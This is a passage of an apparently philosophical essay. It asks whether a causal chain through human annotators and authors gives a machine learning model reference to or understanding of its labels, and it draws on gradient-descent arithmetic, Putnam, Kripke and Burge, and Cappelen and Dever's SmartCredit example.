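# Does a causal link to human labellers give a machine understanding of their labels?

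## How human labels enter a machine, and what understanding them could mean

Many machine-learning systems learn from labels, which are answers that people supply for training examples. A bank automating part of its lending can pay annotators to read old loan files and mark each one "high risk" or "low risk", then train a program on the marked files until its ratings come close to theirs. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also depend on people's answers, though less visibly. They are trained to predict the next word of texts that people wrote, and the word the author chose serves as the label.

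A common reason to doubt that a machine trained this way understands its labels is that it receives only marks, which do not by themselves reveal what they are about. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reply that people have used those words to talk about things, and that this history may be enough to connect a language model's words to the same things, even if the model has no access to that history. Their claim is about what the words refer to. A stronger claim is that the same history could give the machine an understanding of the words. Whether it could depends on what training does with a label and on what one means by "understanding", and there is far more disagreement about the latter.

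### One applicant, one correction

Supervised training adjusts a model's numbers so that its outputs come closer to the supplied labels. *The New Associationism* (Rothschild 2026), a philosophical paper on what deep learning suggests about human learning, describes the standard method, gradient descent. For each example, the training program scores the model's output against the label, calculates which small changes to the model's numbers would reduce the error, and makes them.

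A very small credit model might use two facts about an applicant: two missed payments in the past year, and one year in the present job. For each class, "high risk" and "low risk", the model multiplies each fact by a number called a weight and adds the results to get a raw score. To turn the scores into probabilities, it raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. If the scores are 0 for "high risk" and 1.39 for "low risk", the powers are 1 and about 4, so the probabilities are about 0.2 for "high risk" and 0.8 for "low risk".

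The annotator, however, marked this file "high risk". The training program stores the mark as a pair of numbers, 1 for the class the annotator chose and 0 for the other. It then computes the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's class:

loss = −ln 0.2 = 1.61

The loss would have been 0.69 if the model had given "high risk" a probability of 0.5, and zero if it had given it a probability of 1.

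The program must now compute the gradient, the rate at which the loss would change if a score went up slightly. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) shows that the gradient on each raw score is the model's probability minus the label's 1 or 0.

- "high risk": 0.2 − 1 = −0.8
- "low risk": 0.8 − 0 = +0.8

A negative gradient means that raising the score would lower the loss. So the program should raise the "high risk" score and lower the "low risk" score, which it does by changing the weights. The gradient on a weight is the gradient on its score times the number from the file that the weight multiplies. For the "high risk" score, the weight gradients are −1.6 for missed payments and −0.8 for years in the job. With a step size of 0.1, those two weights rise by 0.16 and 0.08, and the matching "low risk" weights fall by the same amounts. If the same file goes through the model again,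 the scores are 0.40 for "high risk" and 0.99 for "low risk", the probability of "high risk" is 0.36, and the loss is 1.03. Larger networks have many layers of weights between the file and the scores, but the arithmetic at the output is the same.

The annotator may have been thinking only of the missed payments. The weight on years in the job went up anyway, because the label records the annotator's verdict but not the reason for it, and only more labelled files can correct the mistake.

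### Renaming the labels

Suppose a clerk replaces "high risk" with "blue" and "low risk" with "green" in every file before training. The annotator's mark still becomes a 1 for one class and a 0 for the other. The model still gives the marked class a probability of 0.2, the loss is still 1.61, the gradients are still −0.8 and +0.8, and every weight ends training with the same value. The words "high risk" occur only in a small table that the bank's software uses to translate an output position into a phrase on a screen, and the classifier would run the same without that table.

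Qi and Han (2020), in *Gödel's Sentence Is An Adversarial Example But Unsolvable*, make this point with pictures of cats and dogs. They label the same pictures in English, in French, with the digits 0 and 1, and with the English words swapped, so that the cats are labelled "dog". They conclude that a machine learns from the labels only which examples belong together and which do not.

That seems right for a classifier of this kind, though the sorting itself is informative. If the borrowers whom the annotators put together default more often, the trained weights may track something about default, and the classifier may carry a good deal of information about borrowers. But nothing inside the classifier ties one of its outputs to the phrase "high risk" rather than to "blue". If the output does mean *high risk*, that connection has to depend on something outside the classifier, such as the annotators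 or the bank's practice.

*Machine understanding* (2026), a review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues that draws on philosophy, psychology and computer science, describes a real case with the same structure. An image classifier sorts a picture into "class 949". One can look inside the system for the visual features that go with class 949, or test which pictures end up there. One can also look at the system's past. The training pictures in that class showed strawberries, and the people who labelled them were referring to strawberries.

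### Language models and chatbots

A language model uses the same arithmetic with a much longer list of classes. Suppose a training text begins "The borrower had missed three payments, so the bank rated the loan high" and the author's next word is "risk". The model gives a probability to every item in a vocabulary of many thousands of words and word fragments. If "risk" gets 0.2, the loss is again 1.61 and the gradient on its score is again −0.8. The gradients on the other items' scores add up to +0.8, divided in proportion to their probabilities.

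Rothschild counts this as ordinary supervised learning, with labels that come automatically from raw text. Potts, Icard and colleagues call it "self-supervised" in their chapter on understanding in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). The term matters less than the fact that the two kinds of label come from people who were doing different things. The annotator read a file and meant to classify that applicant, whereas someone who wrote a sentence about lending was addressing readers and did not mean to label anything for a machine.

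In the credit classifier, "high risk" is only an output position. A language model also takes "risk" as an input, and stores a learned list of numbers for it, called a vector, which affects the model's predictions about the words that follow. During training, every sentence containing "risk" can shift that vector a little.

So the renaming test gives a different result for a language model. If someone replaces "risk" with "blue" only where it is the word to be predicted, training changes, because "blue" already has its own vector and appears in text about skies and paint. To leave the model unchanged, they would have to swap the two words throughout the text, as inputs and as labels, and swap their starting vectors too. The spelling "risk" therefore has no special role in a language model either. The model has a pattern of relations between that word and the others, which differs from the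 pattern for "blue".

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, calls this side of meaning, the relations between expressions, inferential semantics. One such relation lets a reader infer "she bought a vehicle" from "she bought a car". He contrasts it with referential semantics, the relation between words and the things they are about. Given how language models perform, it is hard to deny that they acquire a lot of inferential semantics. The difficulty is with referential semantics. As Potts and colleagues observe, a system that learns that "The sandwich contains peanut" tends to continue with "butter and jelly" does not, on the face of it, learn what a sandwich is. They add that such training need not be limited to text. A model that also learns from images or sensor readings can associate words with traces of the things themselves, and they regard this as the more promising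 route.

Søgaard defines a chatbot as a language model trained further on dialogue, and sometimes on feedback from people. In a common form of that feedback, raters see two replies to the same request and choose the better one. Developers train a second model on many such choices to score any reply, then adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more probable. A rating is also a label, but it applies to a whole reply, so a rater who prefers one answer about a loan to another has not said which word in it was apt. Some externalists still put great weight on this stage because people are responding to what the machine itself has produced.

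### Four questions about one output

Suppose one of these systems prints "high risk" on an applicant's file. We can ask at least four questions about this event, and much of the confusion in the debate comes from treating an answer to one as an answer to another.

1. Do the printed words refer? That is, are they about a certain kind of borrower?
2. Does the machine refer to that kind of borrower by printing them?
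3. Does the machine have the concept of high risk, something it can use to represent such borrowers in general?
4. Does the machine understand the label, in the sense of grasping what "high risk" means?

Words can refer to something even when the machine that produces them does not. When an office printer prints a rejection letter, the words "high risk" are about a kind of borrower, and an applicant who reads them will rightly take offence, but the printer itself refers to nobody and understands nothing. Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether a language model's words refer. They leave aside whether the model itself refers, noting that one could in principle be true without the other.

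Having the concept is also different from understanding the label. A loan officer in Lyon who reads no English may have an excellent concept of high risk but not know what the phrase "high risk" means. Søgaard reports the philosopher Patrick Butlin's condition that, to understand a human language, a machine must have concepts that pick out the same things as at least some common words of that language. The officer's case suggests that meeting this condition is not enough, because he has the right concept but has not connected it with the phrase. The credit classifier may be in a similar position, if what its weights track can be called a concept at all.

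Søgaard groups these questions together in a footnote, using "having semantics" to cover outputting words with content, having internal states with content, and understanding words with content. This is convenient in a survey of many positions, but it means an argument that a model's words refer can be mistaken for an argument that the model understands them. The printer example shows why the step from reference to understanding needs its own defence.

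### What understanding might require

There is no agreed account of machine understanding, but Potts and colleagues sort the candidates into three broad families. Under what they call internalism, understanding language means retrieving the right internal structures in response to it. Under referentialism, a system must be in a position to know what it would take for a sentence to be true. Under pragmatism, understanding is just being disposed to use language in the right way, whatever goes on inside the system.

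These accounts set different requirements for understanding the label. The pragmatist requires a system to use the phrase properly, which includes applying it to new files, withdrawing it when a file turns out to contain an error, and connecting it with talk of default and interest rates. The credit classifier does the first of these at best. The referentialist requires the system to be able to tell, given a description of an applicant's situation, whether "this applicant is high risk" is true of it. So even under referentialism, which sounds closest to the idea that reference is what counts, the word must refer and the system must also be able to use that connection.

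Chen and colleagues start by asking whether a system S understands a target T, and they insist on specifying both. This removes some of the puzzle about the credit model, because "Does it understand lending risk?" and "Does it understand the phrase 'high risk'?" have different targets. Given the renaming argument, the answer to the first question could be a partial yes even if the answer to the second is a flat no.

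They then distinguish two core accounts. Model-based accounts locate understanding in a system's internal representations or algorithms, and ability-based accounts in its performance. They compare two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a finite table of observations and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION uses the formula *d* = ½*gt*², which ignores air resistance, and gets 76%. If understanding is just the test score, LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. On a model-based account, EQUATION understands them better because it represents how distance depends on time. An ability-based account can also favour EQUATION if the programs are tested on times missing from the table, where LOOK-UP fails.

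In this framework, Chen and colleagues treat a history of causal connection to the target as a possible added requirement on a model or an ability, alongside subjective experience. The most explicit defence they find of a role for history concerns language models, and they know of no one who has developed it into a general account of understanding. They expect little from history alone, as their treatment of LOOK-UP shows. If the entries in its table come from real measurements, its connection to real falling objects is about as good as it could be. They allow that LOOK-UP might then understand some narrow target, but think it too generous to say that it understands gravity.

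### The claim at issue

The boldest view about labels, which I will call the sufficiency claim, is that history alone can give a machine understanding of them. It holds that a machine understands a label if people supplied that label for examples in its training, their own use of the label was connected in the normal way to what it is about, and those labels played a causal part in the training. The claim sets no condition on what the machine learned. Søgaard, who states the core of the claim in order to attack it, uses the phrase "irrespectively of what is learned."

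Two weaker claims are easy to mistake for the claim that the right causal history is sufficient for understanding. The first is that history is enough for the machine's *words* to refer. The second is that the right history is necessary for understanding, but something else is needed too. Neither implies the sufficiency claim. Mandelkern and Linzen, whom Søgaard lists among the defenders of a connection through chains of communication, argue for a cautious version of the first claim and acknowledge that they have no decisive argument even for that. Some philosophers who take reference seriously think chains give too thin an account of reference itself. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) warns that this account can make reference look like nothing more than a line from an output back through the training data to some person's use of a word, and from there to an object.

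All of these claims rest on a theory about meaning. Externalism is the view that what a word or thought is about depends partly on facts outside its user, such as history, surroundings and community. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), which applies the view to AI systems, gives the example of a speaker who says "John is in Paris", and argues that you cannot find out what "Paris" is about by examining only the speaker. Internalism is the view that meaning or understanding is determined by what happens inside the user. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) names Noam Chomsky, who treats the meanings of public words as projections from each speaker's private language, as perhaps its best-known defender.

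Externalism and internalism conflict as theories of the same thing, but a person can be an externalist about what words refer to and an internalist about what it takes to understand them. That person can accept that the annotators and the bank make the credit model's "high risk" refer to a kind of borrower, and still hold that whether the model understands the phrase depends on what training produced inside it.

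## Why externalists place meaning partly outside the speaker

Until the 1970s, most philosophers of language assumed that someone who knows a word's meaning has something in mind that settles what the word applies to. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), the philosopher Hilary Putnam divided this view into two assumptions. The first is that knowing what a term means is just being in a certain psychological state. The second is that a term's meaning determines its extension, the set of things the term is true of. The extension of "rabbit", for example, is the set of all rabbits.

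Putnam examined two assumptions, that knowing a word's meaning is just being in a certain psychological state and that a word's meaning determines which things it applies to. The psychological states he had in mind require nothing to exist except the person in them. Jealousy of a neighbour, in the ordinary sense, is not such a state, because it requires the neighbour to exist. If both assumptions hold for states of this kind, two people in exactly the same state must use a word for the same things. Putnam argued that they need not, and concluded that the two assumptions cannot both be true.

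### Water, elms and beeches

Putnam asks his readers to imagine Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that a liquid he calls XYZ fills its lakes and taps instead of H2O. XYZ looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, and the people there call it "water". In 1750, nobody on either planet knew the chemistry. Oscar, an ordinary English speaker on Earth at that time, had a counterpart on Twin Earth with the same feelings, thoughts and interior monologue. Even so, Putnam says, Oscar's word "water" applied to H2O and his counterpart's applied to XYZ. The two men were in the same psychological state, so that state did not determine what the word applied to.

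Putnam argues that Oscar's word already excluded XYZ, even though Oscar could not have told XYZ from water, because of how people explain such words. Someone who points to a glass and says "this is water" means that anything else counts as water if it is the same liquid as this, and as most of what the community calls "water". If the glass turns out to hold gin, the speaker takes the explanation back. Science has to discover what makes two samples the same liquid, and people can use the word for centuries before it does. If a traveller had brought Oscar a bottle of XYZ in 1750, Oscar would have called it "water" and been mistaken.

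Some philosophers reject that verdict. They hold that "water" applied on both planets to anything sufficiently like water, in which case the counterparts do not differ in the way the argument needs. This objection is harder to make against Putnam's other example, because it needs no undiscovered chemistry. Putnam says that he cannot tell an elm from a beech, and that his concept of each is the same, that of a common deciduous tree. But when he says "elm" he is talking about elms, and if he pointed to a beech and said "that's an elm" he would be wrong. To rule out a subtle difference in his mind between the two words, he imagines another Twin Earth, where people have swapped "elm" and "beech". His exact duplicate there means beeches by "elm", although nothing in the duplicate's head is different. Putnam concludes that "'meanings' just ain't in the head".

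Other people connect his word "elm" with elms. Putnam calls this the division of linguistic labour, and illustrates it with gold. Some people wear gold rings, others sell them, and a few can test whether a ring really is gold. Everybody needs the word, but most people can rely on the few who know the test. Philosophers call it deference when someone uses a word to mean whatever others mean by it, especially those who know better. Not every word works like this (Putnam's exception is "chair"), but "high risk" probably does. A customer who asks whether her bank considers her high risk is asking about the bank's category, even if she doesn't know how lenders decide who belongs in it.

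These cases show that a speaker can refer to a kind of thing without knowing anything that picks it out. Putnam goes a little further and writes that the two Oscars *understood* "water" differently in 1750, although the only relevant difference between them lay outside both. But each Oscar already knew a good deal about the stuff he drank and washed in, so his surroundings only had to settle which of two meanings he understood. The sufficiency claim goes much further, since it implies that surroundings could give an understanding to someone who had no grasp of the word at all.

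### Gödel, Schmidt and the chain

The philosopher Saul Kripke makes a similar case about proper names in *Naming and Necessity* (1970 lectures, published as a book in 1980). He argues against the view that a name refers to whoever fits most of the descriptions the speaker associates with it.

One difficulty is that speakers often know too little. An ordinary person may be able to say only that Richard Feynman is "a physicist or something". That description also fits Murray Gell-Mann, another physicist of the time, yet the person still uses "Feynman" to refer to Feynman. Other speakers have a description that fits only one person, but their explanation of it is circular. They say that Einstein discovered the theory of relativity, and that the theory of relativity is Einstein's theory.

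Speakers can also be wrong about the person they name. The one thing many people have heard about Kurt Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Suppose that a man named Schmidt did the work, and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript and received the credit. On the description view, people who know only this about Gödel have been talking about Schmidt whenever they said "Gödel". Kripke thinks they have obviously been talking about Gödel and believing something false about him. So fitting the description is neither necessary nor sufficient for being the person named. Real misattributions, such as the credit that Giuseppe Peano gets for axioms Richard Dedekind found first, suggest that the story is less far-fetched than it sounds.

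Kripke argues that defenders of descriptions can't solve the problem by changing the description to "the man to whom people commonly attribute the proof", because people can attribute the proof to Gödel only if they can already refer to him. If everyone fixed the name's reference this way, each would be relying on the others and nobody would have established whom the name refers to. The description "the man Joe calls 'Gödel'" does not help much either. Joe may have taken the name from Harry, and most speakers do not know how the name reached them or even remember who first told them about Gödel.

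On Kripke's alternative account, the chain of use through which a name reached the speaker determines whom it refers to, whether or not the speaker knows about that chain. Parents name a baby and talk about him to their friends, other people meet him, and the name spreads "from link to link as if by a chain". Someone at the far end can refer to Feynman, for example, without being able to identify him, provided that each person who takes up the name intends to use it for the same individual as before. Externalists about machines would like to extend this causal-historical chain through a training set.

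### A patient with arthritis in his thigh

Putnam and Kripke were mainly concerned with words. Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, extended the argument to thought, using a case in three steps.

In the first step, a patient has many true beliefs about arthritis. He believes that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that stiff joints are a symptom. He also fears that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, but he gives up the idea and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

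In the second step, everything about the patient stays the same until he voices his fear, including his body, his experiences, and the words he has heard and spoken. Only his community is different. Doctors, dictionaries and well-informed people there also use "arthritis" for various other rheumatoid ailments, including the kind he has in his thigh.

In the third step, Burge argues that the patient in the altered community has no beliefs about arthritis. He knows no word that means *arthritis*, and it is hard to see how he could have picked up the notion. The actual patient believes, falsely, that he has arthritis in his thigh, while his counterpart believes something else. Since the two are internally the same, what a person believes depends partly on the community.

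One objection is that the actual patient never had a belief about arthritis in his thigh either. Perhaps he had a broader notion of his own, which he expressed with the wrong word. But then he should have told the doctor that she had misunderstood him. Instead he accepts the correction, which suggests that he meant by "arthritis" what she means by it, and was wrong about the disease. McKinsey, who defends a more individualist view, questions a different step. He grants that "he believes he has arthritis in his thigh" seems true of the actual patient and false of his counterpart, but he doubts this shows that the contents of their beliefs depend on their surroundings. The way we report a belief might depend on the community even if the belief itself does not.

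If Burge is right, one can have a concept that one only partly understands. Sakai points out in *Incomplete Understanding Without Analyticity* that the argument depends on partial understanding being different from two other kinds of mistake. The patient is thinking about arthritis with an imperfect grasp of what arthritis is. He has not simply chosen the wrong word, or proposed an unorthodox medical theory of a disease whose definition he knows. This makes it hard to treat the argument as proof that community membership brings understanding, because the argument works only if the patient has the concept without fully understanding it.

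### How little a speaker may know

Putnam thinks a speaker's grasp of a word can be as imperfect as knowing a stereotype, his term for a standard description of the features people take to be typical of a kind. The stereotype of a tiger includes stripes. The stereotype of an elm is just a common deciduous tree, and the stereotype of molybdenum may be no more than a metal. A stereotype need not be true of every member of the kind, since there are albino tigers, and it need not be enough to recognise one.

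To count as having acquired the word "tiger", a speaker must know something about stereotypical tigers. The linguistic community sets the minimum, which varies from word to word. English speakers expect one another to know that tigers are striped, but not to know the shape of an elm leaf. Putnam imagines someone who points to a snowball and asks whether it is a tiger. There would be little point in discussing tigers with this person, even if his word had the right causal history. Acquiring "tiger" therefore requires both using the word acceptably by the community's standards and standing in the right relation to a world and a community for the word to apply to tigers.

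Putnam's format for describing a word's meaning separates what a speaker knows from what the word refers to. The entry for "water" would list its grammatical type, its general category (a liquid), its stereotype (colourless, tasteless, thirst-quenching) and its extension (H2O). Everything except the extension is a hypothesis about what an individual speaker knows. The extension is part of the meaning, but someone can use "water" competently without having heard of hydrogen. Burge later had doubts about counting the extension as part of meaning in this way. He thought that meaning is tied to what somebody could understand, and that nobody had made clear how understanding could connect directly with physical objects.

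Burge has a lower limit too, though he gives no formula for it. His patient is rational and generally competent in English, has many true beliefs about arthritis, and defers to the doctor when she corrects him. But if a man who thinks "orangutan" is the name of a fruit drink says he had an orangutan for breakfast, we should hesitate to report that he believes he drank an ape. A misunderstanding that complete tends to block the ordinary report of what someone believes, even though he learned the word from other English speakers in the usual way. How serious a misunderstanding must be to block the report depends on the speaker's general competence, the kind of mistake, and whether he holds himself answerable to other people's use of the word.

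Kripke's examples allow for even more ignorance. He thinks someone can know who Cicero was just by being able to say that Cicero was a famous Roman orator. But he does not suppose that using a word correctly in a sentence amounts to understanding it. He remarks that anyone who knows how "is called" works can tell that "quarks are called 'quarks'" expresses a truth, if "quarks" means anything. A person who does not know what a quark is may still not know which truth the sentence expresses.

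None of the three says that a speaker who grasps nothing understands the word. The minimum they require can be very low, and one could argue that a language model that connects "molybdenum" with metals, alloys and melting points meets it easily, although Putnam later denied that a machine that only exchanges words refers to anything. That case for the model would rest on what it has learned, not on its history alone. The small credit classifier stores nothing that connects "high risk" with loans or people, so it is more like the man with the snowball.

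### Do people agree about Gödel?

Kripke's argument depends on a judgement about a made-up case. In *Semantics, cross-cultural style*, Machery, Mallon and colleagues (2004) tested whether everyone shares it. They gave four short stories in English to 31 Western students at Rutgers University in New Jersey and 41 Chinese students at the University of Hong Kong, all fluent in the language. Two of the stories followed the Gödel case, one using Gödel's name and the other a Chinese name. In the Gödel version, a student called John has heard only that Gödel proved the theorem, but Schmidt actually proved it. The students were asked whether John, when he uses the name "Gödel", is talking about the person who really discovered the incompleteness of arithmetic or the person who got hold of the manuscript and claimed credit.

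Students scored one point for each answer that agreed with Kripke, up to two for the Gödel stories. The Western students averaged 1.13 points (about 57% Kripkean answers) and the Chinese students 0.63 (about 32%). The difference was statistically significant, and a pilot study with other students had found a larger one, about 71% against 33%.

The other two stories followed Kripke's example of the prophet Jonah. Kripke argues that Jonah may have been a real person even if nobody did any of the things the Bible says Jonah did. About 62% of the Western answers and 66% of the Chinese answers to these stories were Kripkean, which was not a significant difference. Machery and colleagues suggest that these stories may have been too long and complicated, or that students in both places did not want to say that a speaker was talking about nobody.

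The contrast between cultures got most of the attention, but the variation within each group is just as troublesome for the claim that the judgement is obvious. More than four in ten Western answers to the Gödel stories conflicted with Kripke's view. In *Against Arguments from Reference*, Mallon, Machery and colleagues conclude from both kinds of variation that philosophers should stop deriving substantial philosophical claims from theories of reference. If they are right, a defender of machine understanding cannot simply assume the causal theory and argue from it.

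The survey was replicated often enough for van Dongen, Colombo and colleagues (2020) to conduct the first systematic meta-analysis of the replications in *Intuitions About the Reference of Proper Names*. But repeating the survey could not settle what it measured. *Individual and Cross-Cultural Differences in Semantic Intuitions* reviews the objections, adds new experiments, and reports that many critics remained unconvinced by the replications.

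One complaint is that the question is ambiguous. "Who is John talking about?" could be read from the perspective of John, who thinks the prover and Gödel are the same man, or of the narrator, who knows they are not. Later experiments found that this ambiguity did affect Western participants' answers. A related complaint uses Kripke's own distinction between what a speaker refers to and what the speaker's words refer to. If you see Jones in the distance, mistake him for Smith and say "Smith is raking the leaves", you have in a sense referred to Jones, although "Smith" is still Smith's name. Students who answered "Schmidt" might likewise have meant only that John has the prover in mind.

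The Kripkean answers are also open to doubt. A student might associate "Gödel" with the description "the man who gets the credit for the theorem" and choose the thief for that reason, without thinking of a causal chain. Kripke's circularity objection is a reason to reject a general theory of names based on such descriptions, but it does not show that the student wasn't relying on one.

Other researchers focus more on how people use names than on what they say about reference. Devitt and Porot (2018), in *The Reference of Proper Names*, had participants produce their own sentences (elicited production) and report that the results "count decisively" against classical description theories. *Testing the causal theory of reference* (2017) describes two more experiments on usage, which support the causal theory for the names of people and places. Usage seems to be better evidence, because a person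 can use a name well and still be confused about how names work.

The chain still looks like a good account of how names refer, although the Gödel judgement is a less secure starting point than Kripke suggested. The elm example is more relevant to labels such as "high risk", because "elm" is a common noun and the example concerns a speaker who knows too little, whereas the Gödel story concerns one who is misinformed. Machery and colleagues had not tested common nouns in 2004 and said that someone should. Their question also did not test judgements about understanding, since they asked the students only whom John was talking about, and John could state the theorem accurately.

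### What the twins still share

An internalist can accept all of Putnam's claims about extensions and still feel that he has left something out. Oscar and his counterpart both reach for a glass when thirsty and put up an umbrella when it rains. To explain this shared behaviour, we seem to need a state that they have in common, and the difference between H2O and XYZ does not help explain it. Many internalists conclude that thoughts have a narrow content, which depends only on what is inside the thinker, so exact duplicates share it. Wide content also depends on the thinker's surroundings and community.

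Some philosophers accept two kinds of content. In *Loar's Compromised Internalism*, Pitt explains that on the American philosopher Brian Loar's theory, a conceptual state has both a narrow "psychological" content and a wide "social" one. Loar gave conscious experience a basic role in fixing the narrow content. Someone who combines externalism about reference with internalism about understanding could say that how well a speaker understands "elm" depends on the narrow content.

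Burge replies that the twins' thoughts themselves differ. *Other Bodies* (1982) begins with a point he considers fairly uncontroversial. Alfred looks at an apple and believes that it is wholesome. If a rotten apple that looked identical were in its place, his belief would be about that apple instead, though nothing inside him would be different. An internalist can accept this, because Alfred may be thinking about both apples in the same way. But Burge holds that Oscar and his counterpart think in different ways. Oscar thinks of the stuff as water, and his counterpart, who has never had contact with water, does not. A review of Burge's collected essays, *Foundations of Mind*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls Putnam's slogan misleading because meanings are in the head, but what makes them the meanings they are is partly outside it.

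Externalists can also ask what the shared narrow content is. It cannot be "Water quenches thirst", because only Oscar believes that. The seemingly more neutral "The clear liquid in lakes quenches thirst" still uses words from a public language, and people can half-understand "liquid" and "lake" just as Burge's patient half-understood "arthritis". Narrow content may be impossible to put into ordinary words. That is a difficulty for internalists, but it does not refute their view, since something inside the twins must still explain their matching behaviour.

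The sufficiency claim faces an objection whether or not narrow content exists. If narrow content exists, an internalist can say that understanding depends on it and that a chain of communication alone cannot supply it. If it does not exist, and surroundings help determine what every thought is about, there must still be a thought whose content they help determine. Burge's patient had years of painful joints and many true beliefs before his community made any difference to what he was thinking.

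## The view that a chain through labellers and authors is enough

Nothing inside the small credit classifier ties its output to the phrase "high risk" rather than to "blue". Putnam, Kripke and Burge argued that people's words, similarly, can be about things that nothing in their heads picks out. Several philosophers have combined these points to suggest that if history and community give a person's words their reference, a machine's training history might do the same for its outputs, because it links them to the annotators and authors who supplied the labels.

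### Lucie's score

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever give the most detailed version of this view for labelled data in *Making AI Intelligible*. They imagine Lucie, who applies for a mortgage online. A neural network called SmartCredit, whose scores run from 1 to 1,000, gives her 550, and the bank turns her down. Lucie wants to know what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her a diagram of the network, which has ten layers of 128 artificial neurons each, joined by about 150,000 weighted connections. It also shows her the list of some 100,000 integers that represents her finances and social media activity. She watches the numbers pass through the network until 550 comes out, but this doesn't answer her question.

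Cappelen and Dever describe a few lines of code that test whether 5009 is prime by trying to divide it by every whole number from 2 to 5008. Anyone who reads the code can see why its output is about being prime, because having no such divisor is what makes a number prime. Reading SmartCredit's weights does not show in this way what its outputs are about. Cappelen and Dever think it would be a mistake to conclude that the outputs have no content, or that they express some property too complicated for people to grasp, because both conclusions come from looking for the content inside the program. Examining the threads of a dollar bill would not explain why it is valuable either, because its value depends on what people do with it.

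So they look at how SmartCredit was trained. Programmers took millions of old cases, each scored by a human assessor, and adjusted SmartCredit until its scores came close to the assessors'. With other training data, the same starting program could have ended up predicting people's favourite films.

An exchange in the book shows why this history seems to matter. Alfred, an imaginary engineer who thinks all talk of what programs mean is loose, suggests that the words on the screen belong to the programmer who wrote them. A philosopher asks him about SkinVision, a program that rates photographs of moles. She asks whether it would become legal software if a perverse programmer had made it print a murder verdict wherever it now prints a high chance of malignancy. Alfred says of course not, because its training made it a detector of a medical condition. The same reasoning applies to the clerk who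 replaced "high risk" with "blue". The clerk changed neither the classifier's weights nor the fact that annotators had sorted the borrowers by risk. If that fact determines what the output is about, the output is still about risk.

### Anchoring an output to high risk

Kripke's account of names, as it stands, does not apply to SmartCredit. SmartCredit has never named anything by pointing at it or describing it, and it lacks any intention to follow other people's usage.

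Cappelen and Dever think existing theories of reference are at fault. Philosophers developed these theories by studying humans, and built in human features that may have little to do with reference. For example, an externalist might say that Jones's visual experience represents a snake because his ancestors lived among dangerous snakes and did better when they noticed them. Programs have no such ancestors, but it would be parochial to conclude that no program can represent a snake.

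Cappelen and Dever propose redescribing the human case in more general terms until the description also fits machines, a method they call anthropocentric abstraction. They warn that the abstraction can go too far. If the theory required only *some* relation to the surroundings, it would do almost nothing to determine which content a system has.

Cappelen and Dever propose that in SmartCredit's case, training takes the place of the naming ceremony at the start of Kripke's chain. For this purpose, they simplify SmartCredit's output to "high risk" or "low risk". After enough rounds of correction against people's labels, the output "high risk" expresses the property of being high risk, because that is the property people were marking. They do not say how many rounds are enough, but they evidently don't think the first correction gives the output its content.

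An advantage of this proposal is that it explains how SmartCredit can be wrong about a borrower. Suppose SmartCredit comes to rely on time in the present job, as the small credit model began to, and rates a very safe borrower "high risk" because she has just changed jobs. We want to say that it made a mistake. If its output were about whatever the network responds to, it would correctly report that she is new to her job. With anchoring, the output is about risk because the people who supplied the labels were sorting borrowers by risk, so the rating is a mistake.

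### Which property do the labels fix?

Labels contain mistakes too. Cappelen and Dever imagine a programmer, Pat, who goes through thousands of old bank records and marks the people who defaulted as "high risk". She also mistakenly marks three people, A, B and C, who did not default. One version of the theory anchors SmartCredit's output to the property the marked people actually share, so the output might be about being *high risk or one of A, B and C*. Another version anchors it to the property Pat intended to mark, so her three mistakes don't change what the output is about.

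The second version also works better when Pat runs out of records and makes up some borrowers. Nobody can check whether an invented borrower was really high risk, but we know what Pat meant by the label. This version therefore still relies partly on an intention, although the intention is Pat's and not SmartCredit's.

The choice of scoring rule creates a subtler problem. The small credit model used cross-entropy loss, which Cappelen and Dever call log-loss. An alternative is the Brier score, which squares the gap between the model's probability and the label's 1 or 0. If a file is labelled "high risk", lowering the probability a model gives that class from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the log-loss, in natural logarithms, from 4.61 to 6.91, or by half. The Brier score, added over both classes, rises only from 1.960 to 1.996, or by less than 2%. Training with log-loss therefore puts more pressure on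 a model to avoid confident mistakes than training with the Brier score does.

Cappelen and Dever suggest that if SmartCredit is often confidently wrong about bitcoin speculators, its output might express *high risk* on a theory built around one scoring rule, and *bitcoin speculator or high risk* on a theory built around the other.

To choose between such theories, Cappelen and Dever ask which interpretation would give the people who use SmartCredit the most knowledge. They adapt this idea from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who holds that a good interpretation maximises the knowledge of the person being interpreted, but they focus on the interpreter's knowledge instead. If a bank refuses all bitcoin speculators anyway, *high risk* may be the more useful reading, because it gives the bank a good reason to refuse Lucie, who has never bought any bitcoin. If the bank does lend to speculators,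 the other reading may be more useful.

That is a sensible way to interpret an instrument. But it means that what SmartCredit's output expresses can depend on the bank's lending policy, even if changing the policy would change nothing inside SmartCredit. It is hard to see how SmartCredit could *grasp* content of this kind, and Cappelen and Dever do not offer this way of interpreting it as an explanation of how it could.

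They also leave some questions about the chain unsettled. If someone in Oslo trains a network on photographs of ducks and emails it to Austin, are the copy's outputs about ducks? If a second program adjusts the weights of a network for Pacific black ducks so that it recognises eiders, without using any photographs of eiders, what are the new outputs about? They find it plausible that many such questions have no answer until people decide how to treat these systems.

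They also don't think that anchoring fully explains how SmartCredit could say something about Lucie. To explain how it could refer to her by name, they use the philosopher Gareth Evans's theory that a name refers to the main source of the information a speaker associates with it. On his account, SmartCredit can refer to Lucie if she is the main source of the information in her file. They use a third theory, based on functions, to explain how it applies "high risk" to her.

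### The ants and Luke

Mandelkern and Linzen see less need to revise externalism. They think the standard version is at least plausible for language models.

They ask us to imagine a picnic where ants happen to crawl in the shape of the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". At the same moment Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts us the same sentence. The ants' tracks don't say anything, however easily we can read them. Luke has said something false, since Gödel proved incompleteness. His message can be false about Peano only if his word "Peano" refers to Peano.

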